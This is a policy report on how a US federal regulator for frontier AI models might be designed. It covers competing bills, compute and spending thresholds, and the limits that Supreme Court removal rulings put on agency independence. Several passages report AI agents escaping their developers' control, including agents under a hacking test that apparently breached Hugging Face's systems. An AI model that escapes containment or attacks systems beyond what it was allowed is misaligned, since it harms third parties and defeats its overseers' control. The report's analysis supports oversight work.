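# Designing a federal regulator for advanced AI models in the United States: structure, industry input, legal authority and evidence of safety

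## What has been proposed and what oversight exists today

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. They write software, work on scientific problems and, increasingly, operate computers for long periods with little supervision. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. No federal agency has a legal mandate to make these models safe, and Congress has passed no statute on the subject. In 2026, members of both parties, legal scholars and one of these companies proposed competing plans for federal oversight. In November, after a campaign in which AI played a large part, the Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. President Donald Trump opposes binding rules.

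Most bills define a "frontier model" by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations.

### How a federal regulator comes to exist

Creating a regulator requires a statute. Both houses of Congress must pass the same text, and either the president signs it or two-thirds of each house override a veto. The statute puts a new body or an existing department in charge and defines whom it may regulate and what it may do to them. An agency has only the powers that statutes give it. The president can tell officials how to use those powers, but an executive order cannot by itself put a new legal duty on a private company.

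The agency then writes rules to spell out what the statute requires, because statutes tend to use general terms such as "adequate" and "reasonable". Under section 553 of title 5 of the US Code, it ordinarily publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, and issues a final rule with its reasons. That rule binds companies much as the statute does. The agency also decides individual cases, such as an application or an order against one firm. It enforces the law by demanding records, imposing fines or having government lawyers sue. A company that loses can go to a federal court, which can throw out a rule or an order if the agency went beyond its statute, skipped a required step or failed to give a sensible explanation.

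Suppose an invented company, the Example developer, has $8 billion in revenue and has just trained a model with 3×10^26 operations, three times the threshold in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Suppose also that it has spent enough on AI to count as a "large" developer under the bill, and that Congress enacted the bill on 1 March 2027. The official in charge would have 180 days, until 28 August 2027, to issue rules on what a developer's safety plan must contain. The Example developer would have until 1 March 2028 to publish its plan and hire an outside auditor to check that it follows the plan. Customers would probably have stopped using the model by then. If the company missed the deadline, the US Attorney General could seek up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If the Secretary of Commerce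 suspended the model in an emergency, the company could demand a hearing and then go to the federal district court in Washington.

A *license* is permission that a developer must obtain before it trains, uses or releases a model. A *certificate* is an official finding that a model met a stated safety test under stated conditions. A certificate functions as a license if the law forbids release without one, but is closer to a quality mark if it is optional. The licenses in the FRONTIER Act go to the outside organizations that assess developers, and no company would need one to release a model.

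An *executive agency*, such as the Commerce Department, answers to the president, who can dismiss its head at will. An *independent agency* is one whose leaders Congress tried to protect from dismissal by the president. Congress usually did this by giving several commissioners fixed terms and allowing their removal only for stated faults such as neglect of duty, as it did for the Federal Trade Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

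### What exists now

The closest thing to a federal AI safety office is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration launched it as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. It tests models by agreement with their developers, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as participants. CAISI cannot block a release or compel a developer to take part.

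Congress has also never authorized CAISI in statute, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so a Commerce Secretary who can rename the office can presumably shrink or close it too. Several lawmakers want to change this. A discussion draft of June 2026 would have written CAISI into law with $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, and a text from the House Science Committee (2026) would require Commerce to set up a similarly named Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days of enactment. Either would make the testing office harder to abolish, but neither would by itself make its voluntary tests compulsory.

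Trump added a second voluntary channel on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. Developers may give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release, and agencies are to write classified benchmarks of cyber capabilities to determine which models qualify. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), the order expressly disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

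The third piece is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes largely voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, though the accord leaves open the possibility of later regulation. Trump calls the approach "self-policing", and companies have no legal obligation to follow the accord.

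The federal government has already made a developer take AI models out of service, without a statute that defines when it may do so or what it has to prove. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The lack of a statute is part of the case for legislation that appeals to the companies, since a law can limit the government's power as well as add to it.

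Some states have binding rules. Tam notes in *United States* that since January 2026 California's law has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, that New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Whether federal law should displace these state laws is one of the most bitter disputes in the debate.

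### From a call for licenses to the Hugging Face breach

The idea of a federal licensing agency for AI entered mainstream politics on 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models, with the power to revoke licenses. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a similar legislative framework, with an independent oversight body to run the licensing.

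Two years later, on 29 September 2025, the same senators introduced the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which went to the Commerce Committee. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and some of the world's largest supercomputers. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) on request. Releasing a model without complying would cost at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The prohibition seems to apply to developers who refuse the test, and a model that did badly in it could apparently still go on sale. The senators now left licensing for later. Within 360 days, the Energy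 Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with options ranging from certification to "potential nationalization" if superintelligence looked likely.

The FRONTIER Act, now the dominant bill in the House, began as part of a much larger one. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. It would have put CAISI in charge of frontier oversight. The full bill would have gone to as many as eight committees, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, so the two split it into 11 bills. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with four cosponsors, two from each party. It gives the central role to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead of CAISI. *The FRONTIER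 Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that only a single line in the definitions creates this position, although nearly all the rulemaking depends on it.

In the same month, an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to download, changed the politics. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own AI agents had probably carried it out. Agents are models that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, and these had been undergoing a test of their hacking ability. By October, CNA reported, revelations of agents escaping their developers' control had made security a prominent subject in the debate over AI.

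The FRONTIER Act grew out of the June draft, but Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, encouraged the view that it was Congress's response to this breach. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, published by Lori Trahan's office, she pointed to a system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week". A month after the bill was introduced, one of its cosponsors, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, still wanted to add language on containing models and hold a committee vote in September, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. The vote did not take place that month, and on September 17 Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November.

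The breach had a clearer effect on the bills that followed. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited it on 9 September when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, write guidance on tracking and controlling agents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act would instead let people sue over hacking by AI agents, relying on courts rather than a regulator.

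### The competing proposals

The table covers only plans that would put a public body in charge of frontier models and omits the bills on liability and data centers.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Date | Body in charge | Main power | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Sens. Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | 29 September 2025 | Energy Department | Test before release | In Senate committee |
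| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | 23 July 2026; Trahan's revisions, 19 November | Commerce Department | Suspend dangerous models | In House committee; Obernolte has not backed the revisions |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | 23 July 2026 | Department of Homeland Security | Order model shutdowns | Introduced in House |
| SAFE AI Act (Warner's) | Sen. Warner (D) | July 2026 | NIST | Verify AI models | Part of a policy framework |
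| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Sanders (I) and Rep. Casar (D) | September 2026 | A federal agency still to be created | Ban and pause | Introduced in both houses |
| Cantwell's framework | Sen. Cantwell (D) | 7 October 2026 | NIST | Set safety standards | Framework |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Anthropic | Reported 16 October 2026 | Commerce Department, through a federal judge | Seek court orders | Private draft |
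| AI Regulatory Commission | Cass Sunstein, legal scholar | 2026 | A new commission | Regulation by commission | Scholarly proposal |
| El-Sayed's framework | Sen.-elect El-Sayed (D) | 2026 | A new independent agency | Ban superintelligence outright | Framework |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Rep. Khanna (D) | Planned, November 2026 | An independent agency, which he called for in June | Bar self-improving models | Not yet introduced |

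Two proposals share the name SAFE AI Act. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed one in July, under which NIST would lead a process to test and verify models. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the other in November.

The bills with Republican sponsors rarely create a new agency, as the fourth column shows. They give the job to Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, whose heads the president can fire. The current proposals closest to the licensing agency that Altman described in 2023 are Sunstein's commission and the plans of the Democratic left. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, wants an independent safety agency and bans on superintelligence (AI that outperforms people in general) and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors. Ro Khanna of California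 would forbid models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place, and would make it a crime for company employees to deploy unauthorized systems. Both accounts come from Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), which has the broadest survey of the field.

The Sanders–Casar bill would stop advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public, which may give the industry a strong reason to want the agency quickly. Maria Cantwell's framework would create no new body. MeriTalk reports that NIST would write standards and that independent auditors would have to confirm that developers met them before release. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and could chair it from January, which matters more to her plan's prospects than its text does.

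Anthropic's draft drew the sharpest reactions. It would let the government stop a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a short list of causes. Even then, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and every other federal agency would lose the power to suspend a model. That clause has an obvious appeal for Anthropic after what happened to it in June. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, accuses the company of trading away state laws for weak enforcement. The same post quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who found the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act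 on rulemaking and emergency shutdown. He added that these are also the powers a president with a grudge against one company could most easily abuse. Both men have a point, and they disagree mainly about whether to fear the developers or the White House more.

### After the elections

The Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, by the count of Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That is a big majority and still not enough to legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join. If Trump vetoed the result, an override with every member voting would take 290 representatives and 67 senators, which means 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. And Trump has shown little sign of softening. When Amodei and other company heads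 called in September for a slower pace of development, the president dismissed the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

Any bill in the table that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 expires with the 119th Congress, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Trahan seems to be preparing for this. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report from November that she was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would leave stricter state laws standing, widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. The changes probably make the bill easier to pass in a Democratic House, but it may lose Obernolte, the Republican co-author who made it look passable in the Senate.

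On 4 December, AP reported that several AI bills and drafts were circulating in Congress, with no consensus on which ideas would make it into a final law. Members had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state rules, or even on which committee should handle the legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, would not rule out a special House panel on AI when asked in October, but some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

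## Deciding which models and activities the agency covers

The committee that writes the law will have to decide whom it covers before settling most other questions. A narrow definition would leave risky work outside the agency's reach, while a broad one would burden a small agency with paperwork from companies that pose little danger. Drafters can base coverage on the amount of computation used to train a model, the size of the company that trains it, or what the model can do.

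Most policymakers have chosen to define covered models by the computation used to train them. Training adjusts a model's weights through a huge number of multiplications and additions, and a developer can estimate that number before training starts. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked, set its threshold for general-purpose models at 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act adds duties at 10^25. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, called computation the most suitable measure available, partly because it tracks a model's capabilities and risks. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, points out that the largest models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so the threshold spares small developers without a special exemption.

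No research shows that danger begins at 10^26. The figure is a rough way to pick out the newest and largest models, and its defenders mostly propose using it only for that purpose. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a filter that should trigger further scrutiny. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article published by Transformer in autumn 2024, describes how that would work. Developers would test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities, and the government would restrict only the models whose results justified it.

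Some would rather define coverage by capabilities, including the Center for Data Innovation, which wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on those relevant to the risks. But then someone must test a model to learn whether the law applies to it. If every new model needs expensive tests, startups suffer most. A developer that would come under regulation by discovering a dangerous capability also has a reason not to look for one. Capability is therefore a better basis for deciding what a covered developer must do than for deciding who is covered.

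### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), proposes starting with the company when deciding what to regulate. Its sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one.

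Their main evidence against the computation test is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which reasons at length before it answers. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations and yet beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Models of this type also improve when they get more computation during use, which a count of training operations misses. It is also unclear whether the count should include the computation that generated artificial training data, or a training run that crashed and had to restart. If a covered model discovers a much more efficient design, it is unclear whether the law covers a successor that needed far fewer operations. Ball had argued earlier, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, that developers try to cut computation anyway, because it costs them money.

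Their other argument, that some risks do not come from any one model, would hold even if the count were perfect. A developer might let a foreign government steal an algorithmic secret, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be dangerous only in combination, such as a skilled agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows about them. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drugs with banking. Regulators can approve drugs one by one because a pill rarely becomes riskier after it ships, whereas a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. The banking comparison fits systems that developers run on their own servers and change every few weeks. It fits less well when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the company's later conduct then has little effect on the copies.

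A rule that covers companies rather than individual models also removes the need to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. The developer would report regularly on new abilities in any of its systems, and also whenever it made a decision likely to add substantial capability or risk.

The best objection came before the paper, when Transformer argued that money spent on a model is an even poorer guide to its performance than computation, and that measures such as the number of users are available only after release, when it may be too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two further objections themselves. The first is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators already know how to treat linked companies as one, and very few firms could claim to be at the frontier. The second is that dangerous abilities could spread to companies spending well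 below $1 billion. They concede that they have no very good answer to this, and maintain only that the leading companies would still need rules of their own. Their sample definition also has a weakness they do not discuss. It depends on whether research aims at abilities comparable to human cognition, which a company's lawyers could dispute project by project, whereas a count of operations at least gives a number.

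The two camps are closer than their labels suggest. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a hybrid is well worth considering. It would cover any company that has trained at least one model using more than 10^26 operations, and would regulate that company's conduct as a whole. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this.

### Coverage under the FRONTIER Act

The text in the US House of Representatives defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. This partly addresses the objection based on o1, because the total now includes the reinforcement learning that taught such models to reason, though it still excludes computation at the time of use.

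The bill also leaves open most questions about how to count compute, and it does not list counting among the subjects on which the Under Secretary may write rules. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could hide much of their work if they are allowed to leave out repeated computations and abandoned branches of development. It also favors counting the "teacher" models whose outputs train a smaller one. Adding a sentence to the bill that authorizes a rule on counting would fix most of these problems.

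A frontier developer is any company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. Whether it has heavier duties depends on the combined finances of the company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model at release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
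| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a published safety plan, a yearly audit, registration, and reports on internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed independent evaluator |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the Canary Institute's blog, puts roughly five companies in the top tier. It supports having no revenue minimum in the bottom tier, because the June draft would have let a well-funded laboratory with no revenue train frontier models without any obligations. The change only partly closes that gap, because a company must meet both financial tests to move to a higher tier. A laboratory that had raised $10 billion and sold nothing would have to report incidents but would not need a safety plan or an audit.

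The bill's definition of an affiliate also needs fixing. Read literally, it covers companies linked "through an intermediary", which might leave out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. If a court read it that way, the bill would encourage companies to split their accounts, which Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the law to defeat. The Kill Switch Act more simply defines an affiliate as any entity that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it.

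Much of the bill rests on the term *catastrophic risk*. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives help that is not publicly available in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
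- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information publicly available elsewhere in similar form, lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The $1 billion threshold is high. An unsupervised model that emptied 100,000 bank accounts of $5,000 each would take $500 million and fall short. If it did this three times, the total would pass the threshold, but lawyers would argue over whether that was a single incident.

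The definition limits what the government can do in an emergency and shapes what a safety plan must address. It does not determine who is covered, and a developer must report some incidents that fall far short of meeting it, such as the theft of a model's weights.

### What the Kill Switch Act would have missed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) uses dollar thresholds to define which systems and companies it covers. A system is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, or one that incorporates it, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. These tests cover some companies that the FRONTIER Act does not, because a firm that has never trained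 a model could qualify by building a popular product on someone else's.

The sponsors introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, but the bill would probably not have applied to that breach. The Homeland Security Department could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident", which must happen outside red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behavior) or other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the breach began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems offered to others. Because the model was unreleased, it had also earned no revenue.

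A government lawyer could point out that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had plainly left when they entered another company's systems. OpenAI also earned enough from its released models to be a covered company, and the definition of a covered system mentions only the cost of computing. The exclusion for "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, is harder to answer. The bill may fit the incident poorly because the text on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, about a week before OpenAI's disclosure.

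The FRONTIER Act handles this case better because it treats "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, with no exception for tests. The bill doesn't define the phrase. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets it to mean that any escape from a testing environment must be reported to the government within 72 hours, and asks Congress to add a definition.

The bills differ most before release and after the weights become public.

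| Activity | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Covers a developer from the start of training; emergency orders can suspend training | No duty specific to training |
| Internal use | Large developers report on the risks every three months; emergency orders apply | Doubtful if the company offers the system to nobody else |
| Release | Report due at or before release | Operator must be able to stop the system and cut off users |
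| Later modification | New report after a substantial change; emergency orders extend to altered versions | No specific rule |
| Open weights | Publishing weights can require a new report | Probably misses a developer that only offers downloads; may cover a company that hosts the model |

However the agency's coverage is defined, it cannot fully control a model once the weights are public. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights among its examples of a substantial modification, so the developer would have to assess the risk and publish a report by the time of release. After that, an emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with them, but normally not a stranger who had downloaded a copy. It is also unclear whether a small company that fine-tuned such a model would become a frontier developer, since its computation total appears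 to include the computation used for the original model.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation, so a fixed computation threshold gradually becomes a less reliable guide to what a model can do. The Institute for Law & AI lists such gains among the developments that could make computation thresholds obsolete. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and a given ability takes that many today. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the same ability will take 10^26 ÷ 3², or about 1.1×10^25, operations after two years, roughly a ninth of the threshold. If it falls sixfold a year, the ability will take 10^26 ÷ 6², or about 2.8×10^24. Both rates are assumptions, and the real one is uncertain and probably uneven.

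As computation gets cheaper, companies some way behind the leaders start to routinely use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A fixed threshold can then cover too many companies while still missing dangerous models, and moving it in either direction makes one of these errors worse.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. At least every two years, the office must review the threshold and decide whether an increase is warranted. The Under Secretary must aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware, but those advances may well call for a lower threshold. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the first review would be due by 1 March 2029. By then, at the threefold rate, the threshold would need to be near 10^25 to cover models of the same ability, and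 only Congress could lower it.

The one-way rule, under which the office can raise the figures but not lower them, lets companies plan ahead and stops an ambitious regulator from bringing in thousands of small firms that Congress never meant to cover. It suits the dollar figures, which inflation erodes, but makes much less sense for computation. The Canary Institute's post proposes the opposite rule, that the office could lower the computation figure but not raise it, which also seems to be a mistake. The EU lets the European Commission amend its thresholds through a form of secondary legislation, and the Kill Switch Act has Homeland Security update its definitions every year, with no restriction on direction. Letting the office move the FRONTIER Act's figure in either direction, with published reasons, would be safer than either one-way rule. Small companies would still have some protection,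 because the most expensive duties depend on revenue and spending. Congress could also cover any company that passes either the computation test or a spending test like Ball and Ramakrishnan's, so that a large laboratory could not escape the law by becoming more efficient.

### Which bills cover the Example developer

Suppose the Example developer, with $8 billion in revenue and a model of 3×10^26 operations, has spent $6 billion on AI over the past 36 months. Under the FRONTIER Act, its revenue is high enough for the top tier but its spending is not, so it is a large developer and would not need a licensed evaluator until its spending reached $10 billion. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses the same 10^26 cutoff and would cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute would also cover it if the developer spends more than $1 billion a year.

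Applying the Kill Switch Act's $100 million test requires an estimate of the training cost. If a rented chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, training the model would cost about $420 million, well over the threshold. At those prices, $100 million buys about 7×10^25 operations, so the two bills' computing tests start out close together. If the price of computation halved, $100 million would buy 1.4×10^26 operations, and the dollar test would become looser without anyone deciding to change it.

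The revenue test might exempt the Example developer for a while. If "such technology" includes the company's older models, it probably passes $500 million already. If the phrase means the new model alone, and the company releases it in April 2027, the law would not apply until January 2028 at the earliest, and then only if the model had earned $500 million by the end of 2027.

Suppose a smaller rival matches the model a year later, when the computation needed has fallen threefold to 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained with more than that, so it would require nothing of the rival, not even a report if the model escaped.

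## Choosing who runs the agency and how independent of the president it can be

The law must also say who will make decisions about the developers it covers. Representative Ro Khanna called for an independent agency in June 2026, arguing that the public will not trust safety decisions it suspects are political. People may suspect the White House of punishing an opponent when an appointee suspends a model, or of rewarding an ally when an appointee clears one.

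People had grounds to suspect retaliation when the government forced Anthropic to suspend its best models. The company had earlier refused to remove limits on using its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the administration had then designated it a "supply chain risk", according to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). Anthropic did not accuse the administration outright of retaliation, and officials may have had a sound security reason, but outsiders had little way to tell. Lori Trahan complained that appointees were deciding "company by company" who got the newest models, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). She objected to the lack of a law, though, and her own FRONTIER Act still leaves most decisions to an official in the Commerce Department.

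The case for presidential control is also serious. Tests cannot settle how much risk of catastrophe to accept in exchange for faster medical research, and voters can punish a bad answer only if someone they elect is responsible for it. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on this argument about accountability to voters in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court decision that now governs the subject. He added that officials who escape the president's control tend to fall under Congress's instead, and quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now a justice, who dissented in the case. The history of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) partly supports him. William Humphrey, a commissioner in the 1920s and 1930s, seems to have got the job through loyalty to the Republican party and perhaps his ties to lumber interests that the FTC had investigated.

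A president might also use a powerful AI agency as a political weapon. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with Roberts, warned in a separate opinion that presidents can now coordinate agencies that used to act separately. A company out of favor might survive one agency's investigation and then face a hostile rule from another. Few existing agencies could hurt a company as quickly as an AI regulator with the power to suspend its main product. Gorsuch's warning is a reason against giving any regulator broad emergency powers, especially now that Congress can do so little to limit the president's control over agencies.

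### What *Trump v. Slaughter* decided

In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats on the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The statute lets a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump claimed none of these and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the lower courts sided with her because of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that upheld the same clause after President Roosevelt fired a commissioner. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump.

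Roberts began from the Constitution, which gives the executive power to one president and makes him responsible for seeing that the laws are carried out. He reasoned that the president can't do this alone, so Congress creates officers to help him, and the power they use is his. Roberts argued that the president can't be held responsible for officers he has no power to dismiss, that the First Congress accepted this in 1789 when it set up the first departments, and that the Court confirmed it in *Myers v. United States* in 1926. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent disputed the history, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). She pointed out that no clause deals specifically with the president's power to remove officials, and that Congress has been creating agencies of this kind since 1887.

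In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court upheld the FTC's removal protection by classing its work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", with "no part of the executive power". The FTC now writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house, and sues them in federal court, and Roberts classed all of this as executive. He limited *Humphrey's Executor* to bodies that exercise no executive power and overruled whatever else remained of it.

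An agency uses executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". Almost everything a frontier AI regulator would do to the Example developer fits that description, from writing the rules for its safety plan to fining it for ignoring them. So courts would almost certainly strike down a clause that let the president dismiss the regulator's leaders only for stated faults.

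The agency itself would probably survive. In earlier cases the justices struck out the unconstitutional clause and kept the rest of the statute, although the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that they did not decide the point for the FTC. Congress might therefore intend to give strong powers to an independent commission and end up giving them to the president. Gorsuch doubted that Congress could easily take such powers back, because a president would probably veto the attempt. Congress could provide that the strongest powers lapse if a court strikes down the protection, but any company facing an order would then have a reason to challenge the protection, and the regulator would lose those powers if the company won. It is safer to grant only powers that Congress would be willing to see a hostile president use.

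In the decision, Roberts declined to define the limits of executive power and did not settle how the ruling applies to bodies without it or to specialized courts such as the Tax Court. Nor did he explicitly address ordinary civil servants or *inferior officers*, who are officials supervised by someone below the president. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Court had previously let Congress protect inferior officers with limited duties and no authority over policy. Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's language was "exceptionally broad" and noted that it cited no exception for civil service protections. A drafter who relies on protections for inferior officers or civil servants is taking a risk, though a reasonable one.

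### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices upheld this kind of protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Trump had tried to fire one of the seven governors, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president may remove them only "for cause". The majority held that the cause must be substantial, that Cook should have received notice and a chance to respond, and that a court could keep her in office while she sued. It did not decide whether Trump could eventually remove her.

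The majority based the exception on history. In 1791 the First Congress chartered a national bank whose directors answered to private stockholders, and Congress chartered a second, similarly independent bank in 1816. Roberts wrote that the founders wanted to keep politics out of monetary policy and that the Federal Reserve follows their example.

Their reasons sound much like Khanna's. Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1790 that if the government directed the bank, "suspicion" of political manipulation would damage its credit. A supporter of an independent AI regulator could argue that a safety finding, like a currency, is useful only if people believe in it. This is a good policy argument for independence, but it would probably lose in court, because the majority relied on the early banks and not just on the general danger of suspicion.

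The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that other agencies may need founding-era precedents of their own. It is hard to think of one for an AI regulator. The First and Second Banks of the United States managed money and credit, but did not write safety rules for other companies or shut down their products. Their independence also came from private stockholders, so copying their structure would give investors control of the AI regulator.

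A majority for a new exception also looks hard to assemble. It would presumably need Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh, the only justices in the majority in both cases, plus the three who dissented in *Slaughter*. Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions.

The majority opinion seems to prevent Congress from avoiding the problem by giving AI oversight to the Federal Reserve. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* quotes the opinion as barring Congress from assigning the Fed regulatory powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy". Deciding whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would plainly fail that test. Barrett asked whether even all of the Fed's existing powers would pass it.

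### One head or five

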